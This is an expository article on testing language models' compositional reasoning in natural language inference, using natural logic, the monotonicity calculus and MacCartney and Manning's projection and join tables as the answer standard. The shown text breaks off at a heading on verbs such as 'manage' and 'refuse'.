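# Testing whether language models reason compositionally, with natural logic as the standard

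## What the test asks and why natural logic suits it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. If the premise "Nora bought a laptop" is true, then "Nora bought a computer" must also be true, so the premise entails that hypothesis. "Nora bought nothing" contradicts the premise. "Nora bought a red laptop" could be true or false given the premise, so datasets label this pair neutral. Researchers have run competitions on this task since 2005, at first with only two labels, entailed or not. The 2008 round introduced the three labels, and two large collections of labelled pairs, SNLI and MNLI, later made them standard.

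A natural language inference (NLI) item is short and has one correct label, so it is easy to score. But the label alone reveals little about how a model arrived at it, which makes it hard to tell whether the model reasons compositionally, building its answer from the meanings of words and the way the sentence arranges them. Natural logic is a family of inference systems that operate on the words and structure of sentences without translating them into a formal language. It suits this test because it supplies the inference steps as well as the label.

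### The models and how they give an answer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "laptop" can include information about a "not" earlier in the sentence. A second operation transforms each vector separately. A model that writes text converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that govern these operations, to improve its predictions of real text. Programmers don't write in a rule for "not", so if a model has one, it is spread somewhere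 through those parameters.

One way to test a transformer on NLI items is to turn it into a classifier that outputs only labels. Researchers start with a model such as BERT, an early transformer that learned to fill in masked words, add a small output layer that scores each label, and fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled pairs. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, gave BERT a start marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and a closing separator, and the network computed 12 rows of vectors over that sequence.

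The alternative is to ask a general-purpose model in words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ended their prompts with an instruction such as "Answer with one word: entailment, neutral, or contradiction." If they could inspect a model's probabilities, they took the most probable answer word as its prediction. Otherwise, they had only the word the model wrote. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer.

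A score means something different for a fine-tuned classifier than for a prompted model. The classifier has seen thousands of items in the test's format, so its accuracy partly reflects what can be learned from that training set, including its flaws. A prompted model may not have been trained specifically on the task, but its score depends on how it handles the instruction and on any bias towards one of the answer words.

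### Right answers, new combinations, intermediate results

A compositional procedure computes the answer from the parts of a sentence and their arrangement, through intermediate results that it uses in the same way across sentences. A shortcut is a rule that often gives the right answer without computing those results. Both can correctly label "Nora bought a laptop" as entailing "Nora bought a computer". A compositional procedure might establish that "laptop" is narrower than "computer", find nothing in the sentence that reverses the relation, and return "entailment". A word-overlap rule returns "entailment" because three of the four words match, and pairs that similar usually have that label. If the sentences become "Nora did not buy a laptop" and "Nora did not buy a computer", the overlap is even greater, so the rule still returns "entailment". The correct label is now "neutral", because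 Nora may have bought a desktop.

Rules based on word overlap did respectably in the early competitions, but MacCartney (2009) observed in *Natural Language Inference* that a program that only matches words cannot distinguish "Booth shot Lincoln" from "Lincoln shot Booth". The large datasets that followed allowed a cruder shortcut. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites natural language inference (NLI) as a case where models could predict the label from only one of the two sentences, which should be impossible when the task is about the relation between them. Models could do this partly because crowd workers who had to write a contradiction often used a negative word, which hinted at the label.

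Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested how well current models can perform using such cues. They deleted every noun from the test items and calculated how much of its margin over random guessing each system kept. On MNLI, every system that answered directly kept between 36 and 72% of that margin. On ANLI, whose writers composed hypotheses to fool strong models, the range was 14 to 29%. Memorisation of a much-copied benchmark could explain the gap, so they also built 368 new items from recent Wikipedia text that could not have been in any model's training data. All eight language models again kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items written without its cues, and the advantage reversed when they removed the small function words that carry those cues. These results are good evidence that the benchmark permits shortcuts, but weaker evidence about what a model does with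 an intact sentence, where the cue and the meaning are both available.

A test of compositional reasoning has to separate three questions: whether the model's answers are right, whether it also succeeds on new combinations, and whether it computes the intermediate results. Accuracy on ordinary items addresses only the first.

The question about new combinations concerns systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of parts and constructions already mastered separately. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, illustrate it with a speaker who understands "the octopus ate the fish" and so can also understand "the fish ate the octopus". In NLI, a model that knows how "laptop" relates to "computer", and has learned from other words what "not" does, should be able to combine the two. Whether a test checks this depends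 on how its designers divide the data into training and test sets. Geiger and colleagues describe a model that memorises a label for each pair of exchanged words, once with negation and once without. It would pass any test whose word pairs had all occurred in training, without working out which word was broader. To rule this out, they made sure that no word exchanged in the negated test sentences had been exchanged in the negated training sentences.

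Passing a generalisation test, even one with a well-chosen split between training and test data, does not show how a model works internally. Geiger and colleagues rate their own evidence of this type as weak because no formal relationship links passing such a test to having a particular internal structure. For the same reason, Vegner and colleagues distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations, a distinction central to a dispute that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn began in 1988. Vegner and colleagues also draw a warning from animal psychology. In one classic task, an animal sees two identical shapes and must choose another pair whose shapes are also identical, which seems to require a grasp of "same" and "different". Later experiments found that some animals were responding instead to the amount of variety in the display.

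To look for intermediate results, an experimenter must know what they would be. For sentences that differ in a single word, with or without "not", Geiger and colleagues wrote out a complete procedure in a few lines. The procedure, a small piece of natural logic, finds the relation between the two exchanged words and stores it, reverses the stored relation if the sentence contains "not", and returns the result. Because the procedure specifies what is stored, an experimenter can test whether some part of the network holds that relation, and whether the answer changes when that part does.

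### What natural logic offers as a standard

Ordinary NLI labels record what people judge to follow, and people often accept inferences that are not strictly valid. In MacCartney's example, the premise is that several airlines polled "saw costs grow more than expected", and the hypothesis is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. Annotators accept it, though a company could see its costs rise and not report it. A survey by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) gives "I like reading research papers" as an entailment of "I enjoy research work", though someone could enjoy running experiments and dislike reading papers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, call this "entailment by democracy". They find it reasonable for studying how people use language, but point out that it gives no basis for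 judging whether an inference is correct, and that a model could score well by reproducing common human errors. When a model disagrees with one of these labels, it is therefore hard to tell which is wrong.

In natural logic, the label follows by rule from two facts: how the exchanged words are related, and whether a word in that position can be replaced with a broader one, a narrower one or neither while the sentence stays true. Both facts are named intermediate results, so the theory can be used to check the working as well as the answer. Applying the rules also takes little knowledge of the world. A model might need to know that a laptop is a computer, for example, but not how airlines report their costs.

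Deciding how two words relate can still take some knowledge of the world. In *An extended model of natural logic*, MacCartney and Manning note that skiing plausibly excludes sleeping but not talking, which is a fact about skiing more than about English. They leave a pair like "system" and "approach" to subjective judgement. The standard is only as reliable as the word relations it uses, so test writers do best to choose uncontroversial ones.

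The obvious alternative is first-order logic, the formal language of "for all" and "there exists" that students learn in logic courses. A program would translate both sentences into formulas and search for a proof. First-order logic can express far more than natural logic can, and its proofs are exact, but translating English into it is difficult. MacCartney tries to translate the airline sentence and immediately has to ask how many airlines make "several", whether there was one growth in costs or one per airline, and whose expectation the growth exceeded. When Johan Bos and Katja Markert applied a state-of-the-art system to the test set of the 2005 competition, it found proofs for fewer than 4% of the problems, and a quarter of those proofs were wrong. Projects such as *NL2LOGIC* (2026) now use language models to translate, so that figure doesn't show what is possible today. For testing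 a model's own reasoning, the more important objection is that a first-order answer key begins with formulas, and a model that reads and answers in English need not form anything like them. The steps of natural logic apply directly to the words and phrases the model is given.

### A short history

Natural logic is much older than language models, and its history is usually traced back to Aristotle's syllogisms. The medieval scholastics added a doctrine of distribution, which described in which contexts a statement applies to all of a term or to none of it. Van Benthem (2007), in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, explains that this doctrine licensed inferences that replace a term with a broader or a narrower one. He finds the same pattern in Chinese Mohist texts of the fifth century BC, which infer from "A white horse is a horse" that to ride a white horse is to ride a horse. The Mohists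 also knew of exceptions, writing that a cart is a wooden object but to ride a cart is not to ride a wooden object.

Modern formal logic displaced this tradition from the nineteenth century on. Teachers of the new logic liked to use an example from Augustus De Morgan: all horses are animals, so all horse tails are animal tails. The first-order version needs nested quantifiers and a symbol for the relation between a tail and its owner. Van Benthem says it is historically false that traditional logic could not handle this example, since the inference only replaces "horse" with a broader term.

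In 1970 the linguist George Lakoff used the name "natural logic" for a logic that carries out inference in natural language. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2014) describe this as a goal and not yet a system. Van Benthem provided much of the system in the 1980s with a calculus that determines which replacements preserve truth, and his doctoral student Sánchez Valencia developed it further in *Studies on Natural Logic and Categorial Grammar* (1991). The calculus can explain why "Nobody can enter without a valid passport" entails "Nobody can enter without a passport": "nobody" and "without" each reverse the direction of entailment, so the two reversals cancel out. But it could not represent words that exclude each other, so it could not infer "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat". MacCartney and Manning added exclusion and turned the theory into a working program. The program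 reached 70% accuracy on FraCaS, a collection of inference problems that linguists compiled in the 1990s on topics ranging from quantifiers to tense. Many of those problems fall outside the theory, which is a reason to build test items from the part of language that natural logic does cover.

### Other compositional routes

A model need not reason this way, and even within natural logic the steps vary. Van Benthem's method for finding which words can be replaced with broader ones starts from the whole sentence and works inwards, flipping a sign wherever an expression such as "not" reverses the direction of inference. Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, describe a variant by Jan van Eijck that marks each node of the sentence's structure according to whether it keeps or flips the sign. In another approach, which they trace to David Dowty, the grammar carries the signs,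 so there is no separate calculation. These methods all produce the same markings. Van Benthem calls his calculus "just one mechanism" for making natural logic precise.

A model could also judge entailment without anything resembling these steps. It could look for a situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false. For "Nora did not buy a laptop" and "Nora did not buy a computer", a situation in which Nora bought only a desktop rules out entailment. This search is compositional by any fair definition, because it depends on what the words mean and how the sentences arrange them, and it can treat "not" the same way everywhere. But it never needs to store the relation between "laptop" and "computer" and then reverse it. An experimenter who searched the model for that reversed relation would not find it, and would be wrong to report a shortcut. Showing a shortcut takes separate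 evidence, such as answers that keep following a cue when it no longer matches the correct label.

Wrong answers also need careful interpretation. Vegner and colleagues point out that a model may have systematic representations that a later component fails to use. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) is more skeptical of the models. NLI accuracy is high on test items that resemble the training data and falls quickly on items that do not, which suggests to him powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. His NLI evidence comes from older models. The fall shows that their accuracy depended on something particular to the original data, but accuracy would also fall if a model combined word meanings correctly but had learned the wrong relations for unfamiliar words.

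## Working out which substitutions are valid

The procedure from the previous section handles sentences with or without "not" by deciding once whether to reverse the word relation. Longer sentences can contain several words that reverse it, and some of those words do not look negative. "No student without a laptop passed" entails "No student without a computer passed", but "Every student with a laptop passed" does not entail "Every student with a computer passed". Van Benthem's monotonicity calculus, which *A Monotonicity Calculus and Its Completeness* (Icard, Moss and Tune, 2017) extended, handles both cases with a few facts about each word and one rule for combining them, and is simple enough to do by hand.

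### Functions that keep or reverse an order

The calculus treats many words as functions. "Without" takes "a laptop" and returns "without a laptop"; "no" takes a noun and then a verb phrase and returns a sentence. The calculus also orders expressions of the same kind, with ≤ meaning roughly "at least as specific as". For nouns and verb phrases, the order is set inclusion. For example, laptop ≤ computer because every laptop is a computer. The lecture notes *Monotonicity and reasoning with determiners* explain that for sentences the order is implication, so s ≤ t means that t is true whenever s is. Everything must be ≤ itself, and if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x must be ≤ z.

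A function f is monotone if x ≤ y always gives f(x) ≤ f(y), and antitone if x ≤ y always gives f(y) ≤ f(x). "Some" is monotone in its noun, so "Some laptop broke" entails "Some computer broke". "Without" is antitone, so anyone without a computer is also without a laptop.

Two reversals cancel, as they do in arithmetic. Moss (2017), in *Monotonicity Calculus*, asks which is bigger, (7 + 1/4)⁻³ or (7 + 1/π²)⁻³, without using a calculator. Both have the form (7 + 1/x²)⁻³, with x equal to 2 in the first and π in the second. For positive numbers, taking 1/x reverses the order, squaring and adding 7 keep it, and raising to the power −3 reverses it again. With two reversals, the whole expression increases with x, so we can tell that the version with π is bigger without working out either value. Similarly, the calculus compares sentences without first establishing whether either is true.

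"Monotonic" has a different meaning in "non-monotonic logic". A logic is monotonic if adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. In a non-monotonic logic, someone might conclude that Nora's laptop has a camera, because laptops usually do, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that she removed the camera. This sense is unrelated to monotone and antitone functions, and new premises don't cancel an inference through an antitone word like "without".

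### The profiles of "every", "no" and their relatives

Determiners, words such as "every", "some" and "no", have two places, one for a noun and one for a verb phrase, and may behave differently in each. In the table, + means monotone, − means antitone, and · means neither in general. The profiles come from Icard and Moss. The examples use the facts that law students are students and that passing with distinction is passing.

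| Determiner | Noun | Verb phrase | A valid inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| every | − | + | Every student passed with distinction, so every law student passed |
| some | + | + | Some law student passed with distinction, so some student passed |
| no | − | − | No student passed, so no law student passed with distinction |
| not every | + | − | Not every law student passed, so not every student passed with distinction |
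| most | · | + | Most students passed with distinction, so most students passed |
| few | · | − | Few students passed, so few students passed with distinction |
| exactly n | · | · | None from these replacements |
| at least n | + | + | At least three law students passed, so at least three students passed |
| at most n | − | − | At most three students passed, so at most three law students passed |

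One finds a profile by making one place in a sentence broader or narrower, keeping the rest fixed, and looking for a situation in which the original sentence is true and the new one false. With "most", either change to the noun can make a true sentence false. Suppose six of ten students passed and the four who failed were the law students. Most students passed, but most law students did not, so the noun cannot become narrower. If instead only the four law students passed, then most law students passed but most students did not, so the noun cannot become broader either.

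"Exactly three" means "at least three and at most three", which combines a monotone determiner with an antitone one. Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed in 1981 that the simple determiners of every language are monotone or antitone in the verb phrase, or are conjunctions of such determiners. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, point out that this rules out a one-word determiner meaning "an even number of", because a sentence containing it can switch repeatedly between true and false as the verb phrase applies to more things.

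The noun place is harder to mark for vague words such as "few" and "many". Icard and Moss mark it as · for "few". A program that Moss presented in *Monotonicity in Natural Language Inference* (2019) marks it as −, and infers from a statement about few people that the same holds of few large people. The disagreement probably arises because "few" is ambiguous. If it means a small number, such as fewer than ten, then "few students passed" implies "few law students passed". If it means a small share, the inference fails, because all the law students might have passed. "Many" raises a similar problem. *Interleaving Logic and Counting* (2025) cites work by van Benthem and Fenrong Liu that distinguishes several kinds of monotonicity inference with "many", some based on sets and others on their sizes. A test item that changes the noun after "few" or "many" therefore can't be labelled safely until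 its writer specifies which reading is meant.

In other cases a profile is usable even though the full meaning is unclear. Icard and Moss discuss the sentence "Most Americans who know a foreign language speak it at home". It is hard to say whether this is true when people know two foreign languages and speak only one of them at home. But on any reading, it entails that most Americans who know a foreign language speak it at home or at work, because "most" is monotone in its verb phrase.

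### Marking a sentence

A profile describes one function. A word deep inside a sentence sits under several, so it needs a mark for its position in the whole. A + marks an upward position, where a broader term may replace the word, and a − marks a downward position, where a narrower one may. Van Benthem's algorithm assigns the marks from the whole sentence towards the words:

1. Mark the whole sentence +.
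2. Split it into a function and its argument. Give the function the same mark as the phrase just split.
3. Give the argument the phrase's mark combined with the function's profile for that argument.
4. Split the resulting phrases in the same way until every word has a mark.

The combinations work like multiplication by 1, −1 and 0:

| Phrase's mark | Profile + | Profile − | Profile · |
|---|---|---|---|
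| + | + | − | · |
| − | − | + | · |
| · | · | · | · |

Here is the algorithm applied to "No student without a laptop passed". Each row splits one phrase.

| Phrase and its mark | Function and its mark | Argument | Profile | Argument's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole sentence, + | no student without a laptop, + | passed | − | − |
| no student without a laptop, + | no, + | student without a laptop | − | − |
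| student without a laptop, − | without a laptop, − | student | + | − |
| without a laptop, − | without, − | a laptop | − | + |
| a laptop, + | a, + | laptop | + | + |

"Laptop" ends up with a +, so the broader "computer" may replace it. We can confirm this without the marks. Anyone without a computer is also without a laptop, so if no student without a laptop passed, no student without a computer passed either. "Student" and "passed" each have a −, so the sentence also entails "No law student without a laptop passed" and "No student without a laptop passed with distinction".

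Replacing "no" with "some" gives "laptop" a −, because "some" is monotone in both places and only "without" flips the mark. "Some student without a laptop passed" does not entail "Some student without a computer passed", because the student who passed may have owned a desktop. The inference holds in the opposite direction, from "computer" to "laptop".

"Every student with a laptop passed" also has one flip. "With" and "a" are monotone, but "every" is antitone in its noun phrase, which contains "laptop". The sentence does not entail "Every student with a computer passed", since a student with a desktop may have failed. The sentence has no negative words, so a rule based on counting them would wrongly allow the replacement. An if-clause also causes a flip without a negative word. In the textbook example from eCampusOntario's *Chapter 7*, a promise of free candy to anyone who buys pumpkins covers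 people who buy orange pumpkins, but a promise to buyers of orange pumpkins does not cover someone who buys green ones.

Each occurrence of a word has its own mark. In "Every student who owns a laptop brought a laptop", the first "laptop" has a − and the second a +. Only the second can become "computer". Changing both would extend the claim to students who own only desktops, whom the original sentence doesn't cover.

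Numbers also occupy upward or downward positions. Icard and colleagues observe that "Any play that lasts more than 2 hours is too long" entails the same sentence with 5 hours. "More than" is antitone in its number, because lasting more than 5 hours implies lasting more than 2. "Any play" here behaves like "every play", which reverses the direction again. The two reversals put the number in an upward position, so a larger one may replace it.

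The algorithm takes the structure of the sentence as given. "Every student did not pass" can mean that none passed or that not all did. "Student" is in a downward position on the first reading and an upward position on the second, where "not" applies to the whole of "every student passed".

Published markings can also contain mistakes. Moss's 2019 slides mark "woman" as downward in "Every young man that no young woman hits cried". "Every" and "no" both flip that position, so the mark should be upward. Replacing "woman" with "person" is valid, because the young men whom no young person hits are among those whom no young woman hits. Narrowing "woman" to tall women is not valid, because a young man whom no tall young woman hits may still be hit by a shorter one, and the original sentence does not cover him. Anyone who generates an answer key by program should check a sample of it this way.

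### The rules of the calculus

Marks show which replacements are safe. The calculus turns them into proofs with five rules:

| Rule | From | Conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Refl | nothing | t ≤ t |
| Trans | t ≤ u and u ≤ v | t ≤ v |
| Mono | u ≤ v, where u is in an upward position in t | t ≤ t with v in place of u |
| Anti | u ≤ v, where v is in a downward position in t | t ≤ t with u in place of v |
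| Point | f ≤ g, where f and g are functions | f(u) ≤ g(u) |

The last rule reflects how the calculus orders functions: f ≤ g means that f gives a result at least as specific as g's for every argument. With the marks in place, the laptop inference takes a single step of Mono. The same proof can also build the sentences up from the words, applying one function at a time:

1. laptop ≤ computer, by assumption.
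2. a laptop ≤ a computer, by Mono.
3. without a computer ≤ without a laptop, by Anti.
4. student without a computer ≤ student without a laptop, by Point.
5. no student without a laptop ≤ no student without a computer, by Anti.
6. No student without a laptop passed ≤ No student without a computer passed, by Point.

The order reverses at line 3 and reverses back at line 5. To change the verb phrase too, one can add a second proof, from "passed" to "passed with distinction", and connect the two with Trans. The five rules cover only inclusion between words; covering exclusion requires MacCartney and Manning's extension.

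Icard and Moss show that the step-by-step versions of Mono and Anti are enough to derive the versions that use marks. They leave open which versions are more natural psychologically or more sensible for a computer. The choice affects what a test of a model's intermediate results should look for, because a model could follow the calculus either way. A model that marks positions first would need to represent that "laptop" is in an upward position. A model that builds up from the words could instead represent the reversed relation at line 3 and never compute a mark for the position in the whole sentence.

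The formal versions write each profile into the word's type. "Every" has the type p −→ (p +→ t), where p stands for a property and t for a truth value. It takes two properties, the first antitonely and the second monotonely, and returns a truth value. The 2017 calculus adds variables and three more rules for handling them, so it can state assumptions about whole patterns of sentences. Icard and colleagues illustrate it by assuming that if all members of any category run, few of them fly. This is a claim about animals, which the calculus does not prove. From "All mammals run" they derive "All marsupials run", by Anti, and then "Few marsupials fly", by the assumption. Because soaring is a way of flying and soaring deftly is a way of soaring, two further replacements under "few" give "Few marsupials deftly soar".

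### What soundness and completeness guarantee

A calculus is sound if everything it proves from a set of assumptions is true in every interpretation that makes those assumptions true. For the laptop example, soundness means that if every laptop is a computer and the words have the profiles assigned to them, no facts about students, computers or exams could make the premise true and the hypothesis false. A test writer can therefore label the pair "entailment" without asking annotators.

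Completeness is the converse, that whatever is true in every such interpretation has a proof. It is harder to establish, and how much of it holds depends on which interpretations count. In a "full" interpretation, the meanings available for a function word include every function of the right kind; a more general interpretation may include only some of them. Icard and colleagues proved completeness for general interpretations and left the question open for full ones. Moss and Icard (2022), in *A Completeness Result for Inequational Reasoning in a Full Higher-Order Setting*, report an error in the 2017 paper that a later publication was to fix. They still describe completeness for general interpretations as fairly easy to obtain. For full interpretations, they believe the five rules are complete when there are no variables, but they could not prove it.

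They did prove a related result for basic orders in which any two items have something below both and something above both. This condition makes extra inferences valid, so they had to add rules. For example, if f is antitone, g is monotone and f ≤ g, then f(a) ≤ g(b) for any a and b, even unrelated ones. By the condition, there is some c below both a and b. Then f(a) ≤ f(c) because f is antitone, f(c) ≤ g(c) because f ≤ g, and g(c) ≤ g(b) because g is monotone.

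None of these gaps affects a proof already found, which needs only soundness. They matter when a proof is missing, and even a perfect completeness theorem would then help less than it seems to. It would guarantee that an inference with no proof fails in some interpretation that respects the profiles, but the profiles leave out much of what words mean. "No" and "at most three", for example, have the same profile. Icard and Moss point out that their calculus cannot derive "Someone does not cry" from "Not everyone cries", a valid inference that depends on how "some", "every" and "not" are connected. Moss gives another example from the FraCaS problems. If most Europeans are resident in Europe, all Europeans are people, and all people resident in Europe can travel freely within it, then most Europeans can travel freely within Europe. Deriving this takes a separate rule for combining "most" and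 "all". A test writer who wants to label a pair "not entailed" should therefore describe a situation that breaks the inference, such as the student with the desktop, and not rely on a failed search for a proof.

### "Any", "ever" and downward positions

English speakers can often recognize a downward position by whether "any" sounds right in it. "No one found any evidence" is fine, but "Everyone found any evidence" is not. In this use, "any" is a negative polarity item, as are "ever", "yet" and "at all". The linguist William Ladusaw proposed in 1979 that these items need a downward environment.

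The proposal explains cases that a rule about negative words could not. Erlewine (2016) contrasts "Everyone who ever ate homemade ricciarellis became addicted", which is acceptable, with "Everyone who visited Sienna ever ate homemade ricciarellis", which is not. "Every" and "everyone" are antitone in their first position and monotone in their second, and "ever" is acceptable only in the first. If-clauses also allow "ever". Verbs can differ in the same way, since "refuse" allows "any", as in "refuse to eat any of the bagels", but "agree" does not.

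The word "any" is evidence that something nearby reverses the direction of valid substitution, but not of which direction applies in the sentence as a whole. "No student without any laptop passed" is good English because "without" creates a downward environment for "any". But "no" reverses the direction again, so "laptop" is in an upward position in the full sentence. Someone who took "any" as proof that only narrower words could replace "laptop" would reject a valid inference.

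Some uses of "any" fit badly even locally. "Do you have any evidence?" is a question and has no obvious downward position. "Daisy wondered whether Phil dreamt of any monsters", from Moss's 2017 lecture, poses the same problem. The handbook chapter *Negative and positive polarity items* adds a broader category, nonveridical environments, roughly those that do not commit the speaker to the truth of the words inside them. "Only John ate any vegetables" is also difficult. It does not strictly entail "Only John ate kale", because John may have eaten spinach instead, but the inference is valid if we assume that somebody ate kale.

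Other items are more restricted than the simple rule predicts. "Few" is antitone in its verb phrase, but *Minimizer negative polarity items in non-negative contexts* (Sailer, 2021) marks "Few students lifted a finger to help" as unacceptable, while "No one lifted a finger to help" is fine. The usual explanation is that "lift a finger" needs a stronger property, called anti-additivity. "No student ate kelp or carrots" means exactly that no student ate kelp and no student ate carrots. The equivalence fails with "few", because few students may have eaten kelp and few may have eaten carrots, yet the two groups together may be large.

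Icard and Moss cite experiments by Emmanuel Chemla and colleagues suggesting that acceptability also follows the inferences speakers perceive as valid. These can differ from the inferences that are valid, because people often misjudge downward positions.

Despite the exceptions, the pattern is regular enough for a program to use. Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lillian Lee and Richard Ducott searched a large collection of text for expressions that occur with these items more often than their overall frequency would predict. Icard and Moss report that about 80% of the expressions the program returned did create downward environments, and that many were missing from earlier lists. Ordinary text therefore contains evidence about which words reverse an inference, and a language model could learn some of it in training. A model that learned that "without" is such a word would still have to work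 out what happens when "no" comes before it.

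## Computing the answer when a sentence changes in several places

The monotonicity calculus cannot derive "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat", because neither "cat" nor "poodle" includes the other. MacCartney uses a longer chain to show which step fails. The calculus can derive "Garfield is a mammal" from "Garfield is a cat", and "Garfield is not a carp" from "Garfield is not a fish". It cannot derive "Garfield is not a fish" from "Garfield is a mammal", because that step depends on no mammal being a fish.

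For the same reason, the calculus can show that a premise entails a hypothesis but cannot show that the two contradict each other. MacCartney and Manning's 2009 model adds exclusion relations and a procedure for finding the label when the premise and hypothesis differ in several places. Each step of the procedure produces a named intermediate result.

### Seven relations

Two sets, x and y, divide the universe U, which contains everything under discussion, into four regions: things in both sets, things only in x, things only in y, and things in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which makes 16 possible patterns. In nine of them, x or y is empty or contains everything. MacCartney and Manning leave those out because ordinary words such as "red" apply to some things and not to others. The other seven patterns are their basic relations.

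In the table, x ⊂ y means y contains all of x and something more, x ∩ y is the overlap of the two sets, x ∪ y is the two combined, and ∅ is the empty set. The last column gives the NLI label when x is the premise and y is the hypothesis.

| Relation | Definition | Example of x and y | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| equivalence | x = y | couch, sofa | entailment |
| forward entailment | x ⊂ y | crow, bird | entailment |
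| reverse entailment | x ⊃ y | European, French | neutral |
| negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
| alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | cat, dog | contradiction |
| cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | animal, nonhuman | neutral |
| independence | all other cases | hungry, hippo | neutral |

The definitions also work for whole sentences if we treat each sentence as the set of situations in which it is true. For example, two sentences are in alternation if they cannot both be true but can both be false.

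Cover is the least familiar of the seven relations. It holds between "animal" and "nonhuman" because everything is at least one of the two, and a cat is both. The final label has only three values, and cover counts as "neutral", but an answer key for intermediate steps still needs all seven relations. For example, every number fits "more than 4" or "less than 6", and 5 fits both, so the relation is cover. When both phrases are negated, they exclude each other, because no number is both "not more than 4" and "not less than 6". A procedure that had recorded only "neutral" before the negation could not find this contradiction.

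### From one edit to the whole sentence

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find a sequence of edits that turns the premise into the hypothesis. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word or phrase.
2. Give each edit a lexical relation, from the old wording to the new, ignoring the rest of the sentence.
3. Project that relation up through the sentence to get the relation between the sentences before and after the edit.
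4. Join the projected relations, in order, into one relation between premise and hypothesis.

When one word or phrase replaces another, the lexical relation is the relation between the two. Deleting a modifier normally gives forward entailment, since a red car is a car, and inserting one gives reverse entailment. But inserting or deleting "not" gives negation. Deleting "former" gives alternation, because a former student is not a student, and deleting "alleged" gives independence, because an alleged spy may or may not be a spy. Determiners have relations too, so replacing "every" with "some" gives forward entailment, replacing "some" with "no" gives negation, and replacing "no" with "every" gives alternation.

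The relation can depend on how much of the phrase the edit covers. MacCartney points out that "in Kyoto" entails "in Japan", but that treating "Kyoto" as narrower than "Japan" would allow the invalid inference from "Kyoto is a beautiful city" to "Japan is a beautiful city". The relation between "Kyoto" and "Japan" is alternation, because they name different things.

Projection uses a signature for each function word, which lists what the word does to each of the seven relations. The table below omits the rows for equivalence and independence because every word in it leaves them unchanged. "Forward" and "reverse" are short for forward and reverse entailment.

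| Relation before | not | some (both places) | no (both places) | every (noun) | every (verb phrase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | reverse | forward | reverse | reverse | forward |
| reverse | forward | reverse | forward | forward | reverse |
| negation | negation | cover | alternation | alternation | alternation |
| alternation | cover | independence | independence | independence | alternation |
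| cover | alternation | cover | alternation | alternation | independence |

The top two rows repeat the monotonicity profiles from the previous section, and the other rows are new. "Early" and "late" exclude each other, and so do "Everyone was early" and "Everyone was late". But "Someone was early" and "Someone was late" can both be true, or both false if everyone was on time. If a word is under several functions, the procedure applies their signatures one after another, starting with the innermost.

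A monotonicity profile does not determine the rest of a signature. "Some" and "at least two" are upward monotone in both places, but they project exclusion differently. If there are any singers, at least one of "Some singer is human" and "Some singer is nonhuman" must be true, so the two sentences stand in the cover relation. But if there is one singer of each kind, "At least two singers are human" and "At least two singers are nonhuman" are both false. An answer key that records only whether each position is upward or downward therefore cannot label items that depend on exclusion.

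Many of these entries also assume that the determiner's other term is not empty, or that it does not include everything. In textbook logic, if there were no guests, "Every guest was early" and "Every guest was late" would both be true. Inferring "some" from "every" also requires a term that is not empty. Test writers can avoid empty terms by using nouns that plainly apply to something, since the answer "neutral" for an item about unicorns may be correct in textbook logic.

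### Joining the steps

A join combines the relation between x and y with the relation between y and z to give the relation between x and z. For example, "fish" and "human" are related by alternation, and "human" and "nonhuman" by negation. No fish is human, and everything not human is nonhuman, so all fish are nonhuman. Alternation joined with negation therefore gives forward entailment.

This part of the table covers the examples below. Each row is the relation so far, and each column is the relation from the next edit. A dash means that several relations are possible. Joining any relation with equivalence leaves that relation unchanged.

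| So far | forward | reverse | negation | alternation | cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | forward | – | alternation | alternation | – |
| reverse | – | reverse | cover | – | cover |
| negation | cover | alternation | equivalence | reverse | forward |
| alternation | – | alternation | forward | – | forward |
| cover | cover | – | reverse | reverse | – |

MacCartney and Manning derive the Stimpy inference in three edits, starting from "Stimpy is a cat":

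| Edit | New sentence | Lexical relation | Projected relation | Joined relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| replace "cat" with "dog" | Stimpy is a dog | alternation | alternation | alternation |
| insert "not" | Stimpy is not a dog | negation | negation | forward |
| replace "dog" with "poodle" | Stimpy is not a poodle | reverse | forward | forward |

The first edit replaces "cat" with "dog". Cats and dogs exclude each other, and nothing in "Stimpy is a dog" changes that relation, so the relation after this edit is alternation. Inserting "not" gives negation. Alternation joined with negation is forward entailment, so "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a dog". The last edit replaces "dog" with "poodle". "Poodle" is narrower than "dog", which is reverse entailment, but "not" turns that into forward entailment. Two forward entailments join to make another, so the label is "entailment".

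The intermediate sentence "Stimpy is a dog" is false whenever the premise is true. This is not a problem, because the procedure only tracks relations between sentences and does not require the intermediate sentences to be true.

### Verbs such as "manage", "refuse" and "permit"

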